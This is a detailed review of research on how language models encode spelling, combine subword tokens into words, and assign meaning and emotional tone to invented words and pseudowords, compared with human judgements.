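In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, Watkins and Joseph Bloom tested whether GPT-J uses the letter information in its embeddings. They trained a linear probe, which is a direction in embedding space, for each possible first letter. The probe that best matched a token's embedding gave the right first letter for about 98.7% of tokens, slightly better than GPT-J's own answers (96.7%). They then removed the part of each embedding that lay along the correct letter's direction.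 GPT-J still answered correctly for about 94.5% of tokens, but half of its errors named the token's second letter. The directions seem to have some influence on GPT-J's answers, but it can usually find the first letter without them.

GPT-J did much worse when Watkins and Bloom asked whether a word contained a certain letter. It almost always said yes, even when it could spell the word well enough to show that the answer was no. A wrong answer to a question about letters therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

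### How well current models handle letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists earlier benchmarks of letter skills, including LMentry (2022), CUTE (2024) and CWUM (2024). Models as capable as GPT-4 still did badly at counting letters and at changing the letter in a given position. The best-known failure was the claim that "strawberry" contains two *r*s.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues published a newer benchmark, *SyntaxBench*, in October 2026 and tested eight models that anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the tasks are now easy for the larger models: counting the characters in a string, saying whether it contains a letter, recognising palindromes, and picking the longest of several strings. After four worked examples, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results.

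The models' scores still differ widely on some harder tasks. When they had to calculate how many single-letter edits turn one string into another, GPT-OSS-20B scored 89% and the others between 0% and 43%. None could reliably extract the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best score on that task was 6.75%. Letting a model write out its reasoning first did not always help, and it lowered one model's score on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%.

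Larni and colleagues also compared English words with random strings of the same length. Most differences were not significant, but in 23 of the 25 that were, the random strings were easier. They attribute this mainly to tokenization, because English tokens contained 3.2 characters on average and random-string tokens 1.9. In the counting task without written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for those with one token to 46.2% for those with six or more. Words with more tokens tend to be longer, which probably explains part of this drop.

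Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of missing letter information more directly by building spelling into the embeddings. They combined each token's usual embedding with vectors for its first 16 bytes and trained otherwise identical models with and without this addition. In their largest model, with roughly 800 million parameters, the addition raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a given letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither version could reverse a word. Small models evidently lack some information about letters, but they also struggle to use that information when they have it.

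### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word's sound rather than its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". The two are allomorphs, which are different forms of the same word or word part. Kim and Lee studied how models choose between them in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026).

They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They collected tokens that follow "a" or "an" at least 30 times in English Wikipedia and take the same article at least 95% of the time. They trained a linear probe to separate the "a" tokens from the "an" tokens, using only words such as "banana" and "apple", where the first letter predicts the right article. Then they tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The probe classified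 41 of 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma, so it can't have relied on the first letter alone.

The probe defines a direction **d** in embedding space, with "a" words towards one end and "an" words towards the other. When Kim and Lee removed this direction from the embeddings, new probes did no better than chance, so the distinction seems to lie along a single direction.

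To find out whether the models use this information, the researchers needed nouns that no model could have memorised, so they created vectors that matched no token but resembled the embeddings of real words. For each model, they calculated the average and covariance of the roughly 9,000 embeddings used to train the probe. The covariance describes how far the embeddings spread in each direction and which dimensions vary together. They then drew 500 random vectors from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance.

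These 500 "bases" were about as far from the average as real embeddings, but they weren't copies of particular words. In Llama, the cosine similarity between a base and its nearest token averaged 0.23, compared with 0.68 between a real word and its nearest neighbour.

Each base z already had some random position along **d**. Kim and Lee removed it and put in a value α of their own:

z(α) = z − (z · **d**)**d** + α**d**

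They tried 30 values of α for every base, ranging from past the typical "a" word at one end to past the typical "an" word at the other. The 30 versions of each base differed only along **d**, so any change in the model's choice had to come from that difference. They used 500 bases so that the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of one artificial noun.

They then placed each vector in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and asked the model to translate it into English. Chinese does not distinguish between "a" and "an", so the sentence did not indicate which to use. They measured the probability of each article after "I saw" in the translation.

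All three models switched between "a" and "an" as α changed. At the value typical of "a" words, almost every base produced "a". At the value typical of "an" words, most produced "an", though less decisively. Kim and Lee suggest that the result for "an" was weaker because "a" is much more common in English. The models had never trained on these vectors, so they must have applied a general pattern rather than remembered an article for each one.

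In ordinary writing, a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee found that its internal numbers already contain a forecast of the noun at that point. In the later layers, a linear formula ranked the actual next word among its top five guesses about 90% of the time. When they changed the forecast along the "a"/"an" direction at the most effective layer, the model switched articles in 84% to 90% of cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved similarly. Artificial nouns also shifted the choice between related forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

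Kim and Lee interpret the direction as information about sound. But they labelled the words by the article people used with them, not by pronunciation. A feature meaning only "this word takes *an*" would also classify "hour" correctly and control the translation. When they asked the models directly whether the artificial noun began with a vowel sound, moving it along **d** had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. They see this as a gap between what a model can use when it writes and what it can report, but the result would also make sense if the direction represented article use and not sound in general.

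### What this means for unfamiliar strings

A model often has better information about the letters of an invented word than about those of a familiar one, because the tokenizer usually cuts the invented word into shorter pieces. In Sato and Sasano's small model, the letter probes were right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% for those of seven or more. The pieces of "brogmub", *bro*, *gm* and *ub*, all have three letters or fewer. A model could use their letters to predict how the word sounds, what kind of word it is, or which known words it resembles. The letters could also affect the tone the model gives it.

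A model learns nothing about the letters in a token that never occurred in training, because no text has connected the token with any letters. The token's embedding is much like the random vectors that Itzhak and Levy used as a control, and their probe couldn't spell a single token from those. The token also wouldn't have a learned position along Kim and Lee's direction, since they had to set that position themselves for their artificial nouns.

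Many strange tokens did receive a little training, however. Watkins asked GPT-3 to spell 124 glitch tokens, 67 of which consisted only of ordinary letters. GPT-3's most likely first letter was correct for 20% of those 67. Some of these correct answers may have been luck, because *i* was the most likely first letter for a quarter of all the tokens tested. But for " gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, GPT-3 gave a high probability to G-R-E-G. The token doesn't start with those letters, so GPT-3 had probably learned something about Maxwell.

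A different tokenizer can restore the missing letters. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, but GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into *Solid*, *Gold*, *Mag*, *ik* and *arp*. All five are common tokens, and according to *SmartyHeaderCode*, GPT-4 handles the string without difficulty.

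## How do word pieces become the meaning of a new word?

Tokenizers split words by frequency rather than meaning, so Llama 2, a language model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as *n*, *ort*, *he*, *astern*, none of which means "north" or "east". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and point out that large models handle such splits well. Somewhere between the embeddings and the prediction, the model must turn the four pieces' vectors into a representation that works like one word. Researchers call this process *detokenization*.

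### From pieces to a word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied the last piece of a word, where all the pieces can first combine. Working mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they describe two steps. First, attention brings information from the earlier pieces into the vector at the last one. Then the feedforward networks, which transform each vector separately, add a stored representation of the whole word.

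To test the first step, they measured how strongly the second token of a two-token word attended to the first. They compared 5,571 such words from Wikipedia with single-token words, whose preceding token belongs to a different word. In layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, the two-token words attended to the preceding token much more than the single-token words did. From layer 3 to layer 17, the two-token words attended to it less. The model seems to use the first token early and then make little use of it, although attention weights show only where information could have come from, not what information the model used.

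For the second step, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into *ca* and *ts*. Because "cats" has its own row in the embedding table, they could check at each layer whether that row was the closest to the vector at *ts*. By layer 15, the closest row was the original word's more than 80% of the time. When they introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or adding a letter, the closest row was still the correctly spelled word's in about 40% of cases.

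The researchers also tested whether the feedforward networks were responsible. They split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing*, then removed the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs came from only about 5% of the layers, but without them the share of words the researchers could recover from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

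The model also uses the rebuilt word in its answers. When asked for a country's capital, Llama 2 was right 95% of the time if the country's name was a single token and 88% of the time if the researchers had split the name in two. For the split names, removing random feedforward outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%.

### The inner lexicon

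Most words that a tokenizer splits have no row in the embedding table, so Kaplan and colleagues needed another test for them. They took the vector at the last piece of a word and put this single vector in place of the word in a new prompt, which asked the model to repeat the word twice. Llama 2 wrote out the original word, piece by piece, 64% of the time when the vector came from layers 5 to 7, even though it had never received such a vector as input.

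Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an *inner lexicon*, a store of words in its weights that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The store is incomplete, since for 22.6% of the multi-token words no layer produced a vector that the model could turn back into the word.

Results from Feucht and colleagues make it less likely that the model in this test is simply reading back the information about the pieces that attention has just copied into the last vector. They trained probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vectors at each layer of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At most positions, the probes' accuracy fell only gradually across the layers. At the last piece of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", it dropped sharply within the first few layers, both for the earlier pieces and for the last piece itself. They call this *token erasure* and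 interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole.

The term "erasure" may overstate the effect. A linear probe can fail because the information has changed form, and later tokens can still attend to the vectors of the earlier pieces. Erasure is a clear pattern on average, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has stored a particular word. Feucht and colleagues tried to use it to list the words in a model's inner lexicon. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

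An invented word should go through the first step like any other, but it has no entry to retrieve in the second. Kaplan and colleagues compared 10,000 real words with nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens, keeping each token in a typical place, so that *ing* stayed at the end. They then classified the vector at the last token as word or nonword, using the labels of the four most similar vectors. This hardly worked in the first layers. Accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

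The classifier was only 61% accurate when it used the second-to-last piece instead, so most of the difference between real words and nonwords appears once the word is complete. It misclassified the rare words "Unitarianism" and "killy" as nonwords, and the nonwords "nonwith" and "quadruropic" as real words.

A model may therefore process an invented word differently depending on how closely it resembles a known one. Human readers may have taken "toutured" for "tortured", and the result with typos suggests that a model could do something similar within its first layers. "Brogmub" does not closely resemble any known word. Feucht and colleagues tested only names that the models knew, so their results don't show how a model processes the name of a plausible but fictional town.

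Waal and Cassani represented pseudowords by averaging their token embeddings, but such averages leave out some of the information in the model's own representation of a word. Kaplan and colleagues compared these averages with the combined vectors from inside the model by using each to add new words to Llama 2's vocabulary. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new words 40.2% of the time with the combined vectors and 11.7% with the averages. For English, the figures were 17.1% and 7.1%.

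### Not all models combine pieces in the same way

In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) asked how well simple arithmetic on the vectors of a word's pieces can predict the vector of the whole word. They collected 3,432 English words that are single tokens in six models but can also be split into two existing tokens, such as "limit" into *li* and *mit*. The six models come from five families: Llama (3 and 3.1), Aya Expanse, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Falcon.

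Their first test concerned *structural similarity*. They ran each piece through the model separately and added the two vectors. The sums don't have to land on the whole-word vectors, but they may form the same pattern in space, turned to a different angle. To check this, the researchers looked for the rotation W (reflections were also allowed) that makes

Σ_i |W x_i − y_i|²

as small as possible, where x_i is the sum of the pieces of word i and y_i is the vector of the whole word. They found W with 2,745 of the words and tested it on the remaining 687, counting how often the rotated sum was closest to the correct word.

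Addition worked better than multiplying the vectors or taking their difference, but the models fell into three groups:

| Models | Match between added pieces and whole words |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | High, and maintained into the last layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good in early layers, then falls in later ones |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate for the embeddings, then drops almost at once |

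The Llama models did much better when the researchers fed in both pieces together, so that attention could connect them. The match was then high in the middle layers. This fits the account of Kaplan and colleagues, in which attention has to combine the pieces before the model can form a word. In Aya and Gemma, by contrast, much of the whole-word vector can be predicted from the pieces even when attention has not connected them.

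The second test was about *semantic decomposability*, or whether a word's meaning can be broken down into parts. "Progress" counts as a root word in the dataset, while "hotpot" and "prepared" have meaningful parts. A probe on the added vectors could tell the two kinds apart in every model and at every layer, scoring above 80 out of 100, compared with about 56 for guessing. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the sums preserve the content of the words. The result may not show this, because a probe could do well just by detecting common endings such as *-ed*.

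For *form retention*, probes predicted the number of letters in a word from its vector. Guessing would be right about 3.5% of the time, and the probes did far better in all six models. They were most accurate in the early layers, got worse in the middle and recovered somewhat towards the end. Accuracy fell fastest in the Llama models and least in Aya and Gemma, which gives the same three groups as before.

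The base versions of the models had nearly the same structural patterns as the instruction-tuned versions, so the differences must arise in the original training. Peng and colleagues suspect that the mix of training text causes them, but the developers have not published enough about it for anyone to check. Their dataset contains only real words. An invented word has no whole-word vector to compare with, so the test cannot show which of the three patterns would apply to "brogmub".

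### Rules or analogy?

When a model has to use a word it cannot retrieve, it must generalise from words it has seen. It might have learned a rule, such as "adjectives in *-ish* form nouns with *-ness*", or it might compare the new word with similar known words and follow their example. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tried to tell these apart by having GPT-J turn invented adjectives into nouns. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public.

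English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Some classes of adjectives are regular. Those in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* ("availability"), and those in *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfishness"). Other classes vary, such as adjectives in *-ive*, which lean towards *-ity*, and those in *-ous*, which lean towards *-ness*, both with many exceptions. Only the variable classes can show whether a model uses a rule or an analogy, because both lead to the same ending in the regular classes.

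The researchers trained two much simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The rule-based program compares word pairs and works out rules of varying generality. It scores each rule's reliability by how often the rule works among the words it could apply to, and lowers the score if there are few such words. For a new adjective, it applies the most reliable rule that fits.

The analogical program keeps all the examples and makes no rules. For each ending it adds up the support from known words:

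support = Σ_j n_j · s_j

Here s_j is how similar the known adjective j sounds to the new one. In one version of the program, n_j is the number of times the noun formed from that adjective occurs in the Pile. In the other, n_j is 1, so every distinct word counts equally, however common it is. The rule-based program has the same two versions.

The programs differ on which noun to form from the invented adjective "pepulative". The best rule for words in *-tive* gives "pepulativity". Most of the similar adjectives also take *-ity*. Among the nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*. But "manipulative" is one of the closest neighbours, and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogical program that counts every occurrence therefore produces "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

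Hofmann and colleagues used 12 prompts to test 50 invented adjectives in each class, none of which occurred in the Pile. The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
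| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The analogy program that counted every occurrence best matched GPT-J's choices in both variable classes. Its advantage was fairly small, and for *-ive* it did not differ statistically significantly from the closest rule-based version. The programs leave about 30% of GPT-J's choices in these classes unexplained.

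Word frequency provides a second line of evidence that GPT-J works by analogy rather than by rule. If GPT-J had a rule for adjectives ending in *-ish*, it would not need to store "selfishness", and the noun's frequency in training shouldn't matter. The researchers took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. In all ten classes of adjectives they examined, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer, though the effect was smaller in the most regular classes. Analogy predicts this pattern because a rare noun gets enough support when similar words all take the same ending, but the model depends more on its memory of the noun when they take different endings.

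Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these classes. The frequency test is evidence against the idea that GPT-J builds regular nouns each time and never stores them. But the test used nouns that GPT-J had seen, and a model could store those and still apply a rule to a new adjective. For invented words in the regular classes, rules and analogy explain the results equally well. The case for analogy with new words therefore rests mostly on adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous*.

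People also seem to use analogy, but they weigh the examples differently than language models do. The researchers asked 22 native speakers to choose between the nouns. The analogical program that counts each word once matched the majority's choice most often, on 76% of the *-ive* adjectives and 64% of the *-ous* ones. GPT-J matched it on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. A single very common word can sway a language model more than a person. Most of the participants came from a university community, so their vocabulary may also differ from the web text in the Pile.

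Another comparison suggests that people get more help from familiar parts than GPT-J does. Among 2,835 rare words, people found the words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", more familiar than the others, while GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. Probability is only a rough equivalent of familiarity, however.

### When the pieces mislead

Recognising the parts of a word is harder when the tokenizer splits them. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, gives the example of "misgovern". A person who has never seen the word can divide it into *mis-* and *govern* and work out that it means governing badly, but GPT-4's tokenizer divides it into *mis*, *g* and *overn*, which breaks up *govern*.

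The first piece of "misgovern", "mis", happens to match the prefix. The second, "g", could begin many different words, and the third, "overn", is not a meaningful part of English. Related words don't help either, because "government", "governance" and "governor" are each a single token in GPT-4 and share no piece with "misgovern".

If "misgovern" was frequent enough in training, the model could retrieve it from its inner lexicon once it reaches *overn*. Otherwise, it could use what it has learned about the letters inside tokens to connect *g* and *overn* with "govern". If that fails too, it has only the associations of the individual pieces. Haslett uses "misgovern" as an example and did not test it, so we don't know which of these GPT-4 relies on.

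A split that ignores a word's structure can still be useful. The same tokenizer splits "encodings" into *enc* and *odings*, but "encoders" also begins with *enc*, so the model can still learn that the two words are related. However, it may also link unrelated words that share a piece.

Haslett tested this with Chinese characters. Many contain a *radical*, a component that often hints at the meaning. For example, the characters for "tea" and "stem" both contain the "grass" radical. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and because the standard code lists characters by radical, those with the same radical often begin with the same bytes. As a result, they often, but not always, begin with the same token. For GPT-4o, the character for "camel" shares its first token with the one for "tailbone", which has a different radical, but not with another character that has the same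 "horse" radical as "camel".

Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether pairs of characters had the same radical. A shared first token raised the probability of a "yes" by about 22 percentage points for GPT-4, 54 for GPT-4o and 43 for Llama, after controlling for whether the radicals matched and how similar the characters were in meaning. GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to answer yes for pairs that shared only the token than for pairs that shared only the radical.

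That question draws attention to the written form, so Haslett also asked the models to rate how similar the characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5. All three again rated pairs with the same first token higher, by about 0.26 points for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama. This is the most direct evidence that the way a character is split into tokens changes the meaning a model assigns to it.

GPT-4 was worse at recognizing that two characters had the same radical when each character was a single token. It gave the correct answer, "yes", an average probability of 22% for these pairs, compared with 99% when the tokenizer split both characters into three bytes each, even though the split characters are rarer. When a whole character is one token, the model doesn't see the bytes that would have indicated the radical.

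In a final experiment covering 12 European languages, the models had to pick which of five words was unlike the others. In one English item, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" all end in the token *ing*, but "whimpering" ends in *pering*. Since all five have the same suffix, the models should choose "whimpering" no more often than the 20% expected by chance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different final token 34% of the time, and Llama picked it 26% of the time. The effect was significant for all three models even in English, so a large amount of training text doesn't remove it.

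These results can be true even if early layers replace the pieces with a whole word, though the two seem to contradict each other. Kaplan and colleagues counted a success when the right word was the closest one, so some trace of the pieces could remain. In their test with capitals, splitting a country's name in two lowered Llama 2's score by seven percentage points. The distortion might also arise during training, if a model learned and stored slightly wrong meanings for words with misleading pieces. Haslett's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also presented words and characters alone, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary sentences.

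### Defining a word without knowing where it came from

Chinese internet slang shows the reverse problem, where a model gets the meaning right but not how the word was made. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 4,759 recent expressions. Some are abbreviations, such as "yyds", which takes the first letter of each romanised syllable in a phrase meaning "forever legendary". Others replace words with ones that sound similar, such as "886", which resembles "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. A few split a character into its visual parts and write them separately.

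The models first had to define each expression without any context. Another language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human judges 95% of the time on a sample of 1,000. The best model, Kimi-K2.5 from early 2026, scored 67.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.9%, and most of the others scored below 40%. All the models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

For expressions based on sound or on split characters, the models also had to give the original phrase. Zhao and colleagues then looked at the expressions that a model had defined correctly and calculated

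failure rate = defined but not restored / all defined.

For Chinese phrases disguised with similar-sounding characters, the rate was 24% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 28% for Kimi-K2.5 and 54% for the largest Gemma 3 model. Each expression appeared in a sentence that provided context. For split characters, the rate was 39% for Kimi-K2.5 and 57% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but these figures are rough because there were only 23 split characters.

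The models mostly failed by giving a paraphrase. The scoring accepted only an exact match, so some failures are near misses. But Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained in one task that 石乐志 is a sound-based disguise for 失了智, "to lose one's wits", and then wrote 失智, which means "dementia", when another task asked it to restore the phrase.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use slang online without explaining its origin, so models learn what it means but not what it came from. They add that training text rarely includes examples of restoring the original phrase. No one has directly tested either explanation yet, but the first would fit an inner lexicon that stores an expression as a unit. All of these expressions were in real use, so the model may have already learned their definitions. A correct definition therefore does not show that the model worked out the meaning from the pieces.

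GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define 1,058 of the expressions. With one example sentence per expression, the models could define 37% to 50% of them, and with three sentences, 53% to 67%. A language model that had been given the definitions wrote these sentences, so they may have revealed more about the meanings than ordinary text would.

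## What tone do models give to invented words and names, and do people agree?

People agree to some extent about which invented words sound pleasant. A language model could make similar judgements because the pieces of a word like "brogmub" also occur in real words, and the embeddings of those pieces contain information about how people use the real words. Researchers who compare models with people on valence, emotion, the senses, shape and gender usually find some agreement, but a much simpler program can sometimes match people just as well.

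### Valence in the word pieces

Waal and Cassani studied valence in three experiments. In the first, they applied their linear valence formula, fitted to real words, to 1,500 pseudowords. They fitted the formula with ridge regression, which keeps the weights small so that a formula with hundreds of inputs doesn't fit chance patterns in the training words.

The researchers tested five models. GPT-2 Medium and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 predict the next token. BERT, its multilingual version M-BERT and the later variant RoBERTa fill in missing words. For comparison, the researchers also fitted the formula to counts of the 26 letters. The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and people's ratings, where 0 means no relation.

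| Information used | All 1,500 pseudowords | Most negative quarter | Most positive quarter | 309 without a close real neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| BERT | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| M-BERT | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

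All five models agreed with people to some degree. People didn't agree perfectly with one another either, and the correlation between the two halves of Gatti and colleagues' participants was only 0.59. But Llama, the best model, did no better than letter counts on the full set. On the 309 pseudowords that don't closely resemble one real word, letter counts did much better than every model.

All the models except GPT-2 did better than letter counts at ranking the most negative pseudowords. Correlations within each quarter of the pseudowords are lower than those for the full set, partly because the ratings vary less. Llama's correlation was 0.30 among the most negative pseudowords but only 0.12 among the most positive, where letter counts and RoBERTa had no statistically significant results. Waal and Cassani connect this difference to the theory that languages use sound to signal danger quickly.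 It could also arise if people agreed less when ranking pleasant-sounding words.

Waal and Cassani also suggest that Llama benefited from its multilingual training and large vocabulary. But it is also the newest and largest of the five models, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Does a sentence override the word's tone?

In the second experiment, Waal and Cassani put pseudowords into sentences. They collected sets of four or five words with similar valence and had Gemma, a language model from Google, write a short sentence from each set, without negation or irony. They then edited the sentences to leave a gap for a noun at the end. One negative sentence was "A nauseating stench from the trashy slaughterhouse created a lot of ...". They put each of 51 of the 309 pseudowords into 100 sentences, ranging from very negative to very positive, for 5,100 combinations.

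For each combination, they took the pseudoword's vector after the last layer and applied the formula from the first experiment to it. They then calculated

shift = valence predicted in the sentence − valence predicted from the pieces alone.

In M-BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, the shift in a pseudoword's predicted valence depended mainly on the sentence. Negative sentences lowered it and positive sentences raised it, whatever people thought of the word on its own. RoBERTa was the only model in which the pseudoword's own valence had a significant overall effect. Its shifts were largest when the word and sentence clashed, such as when a negative pseudoword appeared in a positive sentence. BERT showed no clear pattern.

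Waal and Cassani conclude that the sentence almost completely determines a pseudoword's tone in M-BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, while RoBERTa preserves more of the word's own tone. The first conclusion fits the large effect of the sentence, but the second doesn't follow from the shifts. If a sentence erased the word's tone completely, every pseudoword would end up with the same valence, and the words that started furthest from that value would shift the most, which is the pattern in RoBERTa. If each word kept its own tone and the sentence added a fixed amount, all the words would shift equally. Testing whether a model preserves the word's tone would require comparing its final predictions for different words in the same sentence.

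The sizes of the shifts are also hard to trust. The researchers trained the formula on input embeddings but applied it to vectors from the last layer, where the same numbers may encode different information. They checked this with BERT by averaging each word's last-layer vectors over 50 sentences. For 66% of words, the input embedding was closer to that word's own average than to any other word's, so the two kinds of vector are at least comparable in BERT. But for Llama, the average shift was 18 points, even though the word ratings only run from 1 to 9.

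### Can an invented word change a sentence?

The third experiment tested instead how the pseudoword affects the sentence. Waal and Cassani filled each gap with ten neutral words to which the model assigned high probability, and trained a new formula to predict the sentence's valence from a single vector for the whole sentence. They then inserted the pseudowords and measured how much the prediction changed.

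*Is a cute puyfred cute?* found that in GPT-2 and M-BERT, a pseudoword that people find unpleasant, such as "puyfred", made a positive sentence slightly more negative. The pseudoword effect was very small in GPT-2, at roughly a tenth of a point. Negative real words had a similar but stronger effect.

The results for Llama and RoBERTa were inconsistent, probably because the new formula didn't work for them. On sentences with neutral words, the formula's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the true valence for GPT-2 and M-BERT, but only about 0.04 for Llama and RoBERTa. With correlations that low, the formula can't show whether a pseudoword changes a sentence's valence in those two models. The paper's text calls the Llama predictions the most accurate, but its table contradicts this.

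The GPT-2 result comes from how its sentence vector was computed, which was by averaging the vectors of all the tokens, including the pseudoword's. GPT-2 can't pass information backwards, so a pseudoword at the end can't change the vectors of the words before it, and the average changes mainly because it includes the pseudoword's own vectors. M-BERT provides better evidence because its sentence vector comes from a separate marker that can take in information from every word.

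Waal and Cassani had no human ratings of pseudowords in sentences, so neither experiment shows which model behaves most like people.

### Emotions and the senses

In 2022, Sabbatino and colleagues tried to predict how people would score 68 nonsense words for six emotions. They used small neural networks that received each word's letters or speech sounds. The best network was trained on real words, and its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.17 with people's scores. Networks trained on 204 other nonsense words did worse, possibly because they had too few examples to learn from.

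That same year, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022), in *Signal in Noise*, looked at how a model represents random strings of letters. They used CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds each word's vector from its characters and so avoids the effects of tokenization. They gave it 40,000 common English words, 20,000 pseudowords and 40,000 random strings, then reduced the vectors to a simple map. On one axis, scaled from 0 to 1, the median was 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for pseudowords and 0.17 for random strings.

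A classifier trained on the original vectors distinguished new words from random strings with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to sort pseudowords into one of these two groups, it classed 64% as words. Chu and colleagues measured how much a string looks like a word, not its tone. The two may be connected, because Spanish readers in the study by Martínez-Tomás and colleagues gave lower valence ratings to strings that looked less like Spanish. CharacterBERT has the information needed to show the same bias, but the experiment didn't test for it.

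In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict how strongly people associate a word with each of 11 kinds of experience: the five traditional senses, sensations inside the body, and actions with the hand, foot, head, mouth or torso. The network learned from BERT's vectors for real words. They then applied it to pseudowords and, for each kind of experience, selected 12 with high predicted scores.

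In one test, 281 students saw seven pseudowords at a time, three that the network had scored high for one kind of experience and four that it had scored low, and picked the three that fitted that experience best. Someone who guessed would pick each high-scoring word 42.9% of the time. The network's scores correlated significantly with how often students picked the words for 6 of the 11 kinds of experience, including sensations inside the body (0.73), hearing (0.69) and sight (0.56). The correlation was not significant for touch, smell or actions with the foot, head or mouth.

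These correlations are higher than those for valence, but the researchers had chosen words with very high or very low scores, which makes a correlation easier to find. Some words also contain obvious clues. Gupta and colleagues removed strings that were one edit away from a real word or shared its stem, but "crilollering", which the network linked to hearing, still contains all but the first letter of "hollering". "Sweadles", which it linked to the hand and arm, is two edits from "swaddles". Endings may have helped too, since students often connected words containing *tion* with sensations inside the body, and many English nouns for mental states end in *tion*.

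### Round and spiky words

"Bouba" and "kiki" are poor test words for a language model because so many texts describe the experiment and its result. A model can match them to the right shapes without being able to tell which words sound round in general.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) used less famous words. They gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chat model, ten invented words that people find round-sounding and ten that people find spiky-sounding. They asked each model 1,000 times whether each word referred to a round or a spiky shape. ChatGPT answered "round" for 79% of the round-sounding words and 49% of the spiky-sounding ones. For Vicuna, the figures were 38% and 32%. The pattern remained without "maluma" and "takete", which are examples from the original study of people. But the other words also came from that study, so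 the models may have seen some of them during training.

Other researchers built new words to avoid this problem. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) tested two versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They combined syllables such as "loo" and "nah" into round-sounding words, and syllables such as "kee" and "puh" into spiky-sounding ones. CLIP passed only if it chose a fitting word for both the curved and the jagged shape in a pair. It passed about 80% of the time with English adjectives meaning "curved" or "sharp", but did not reliably beat chance with invented words.

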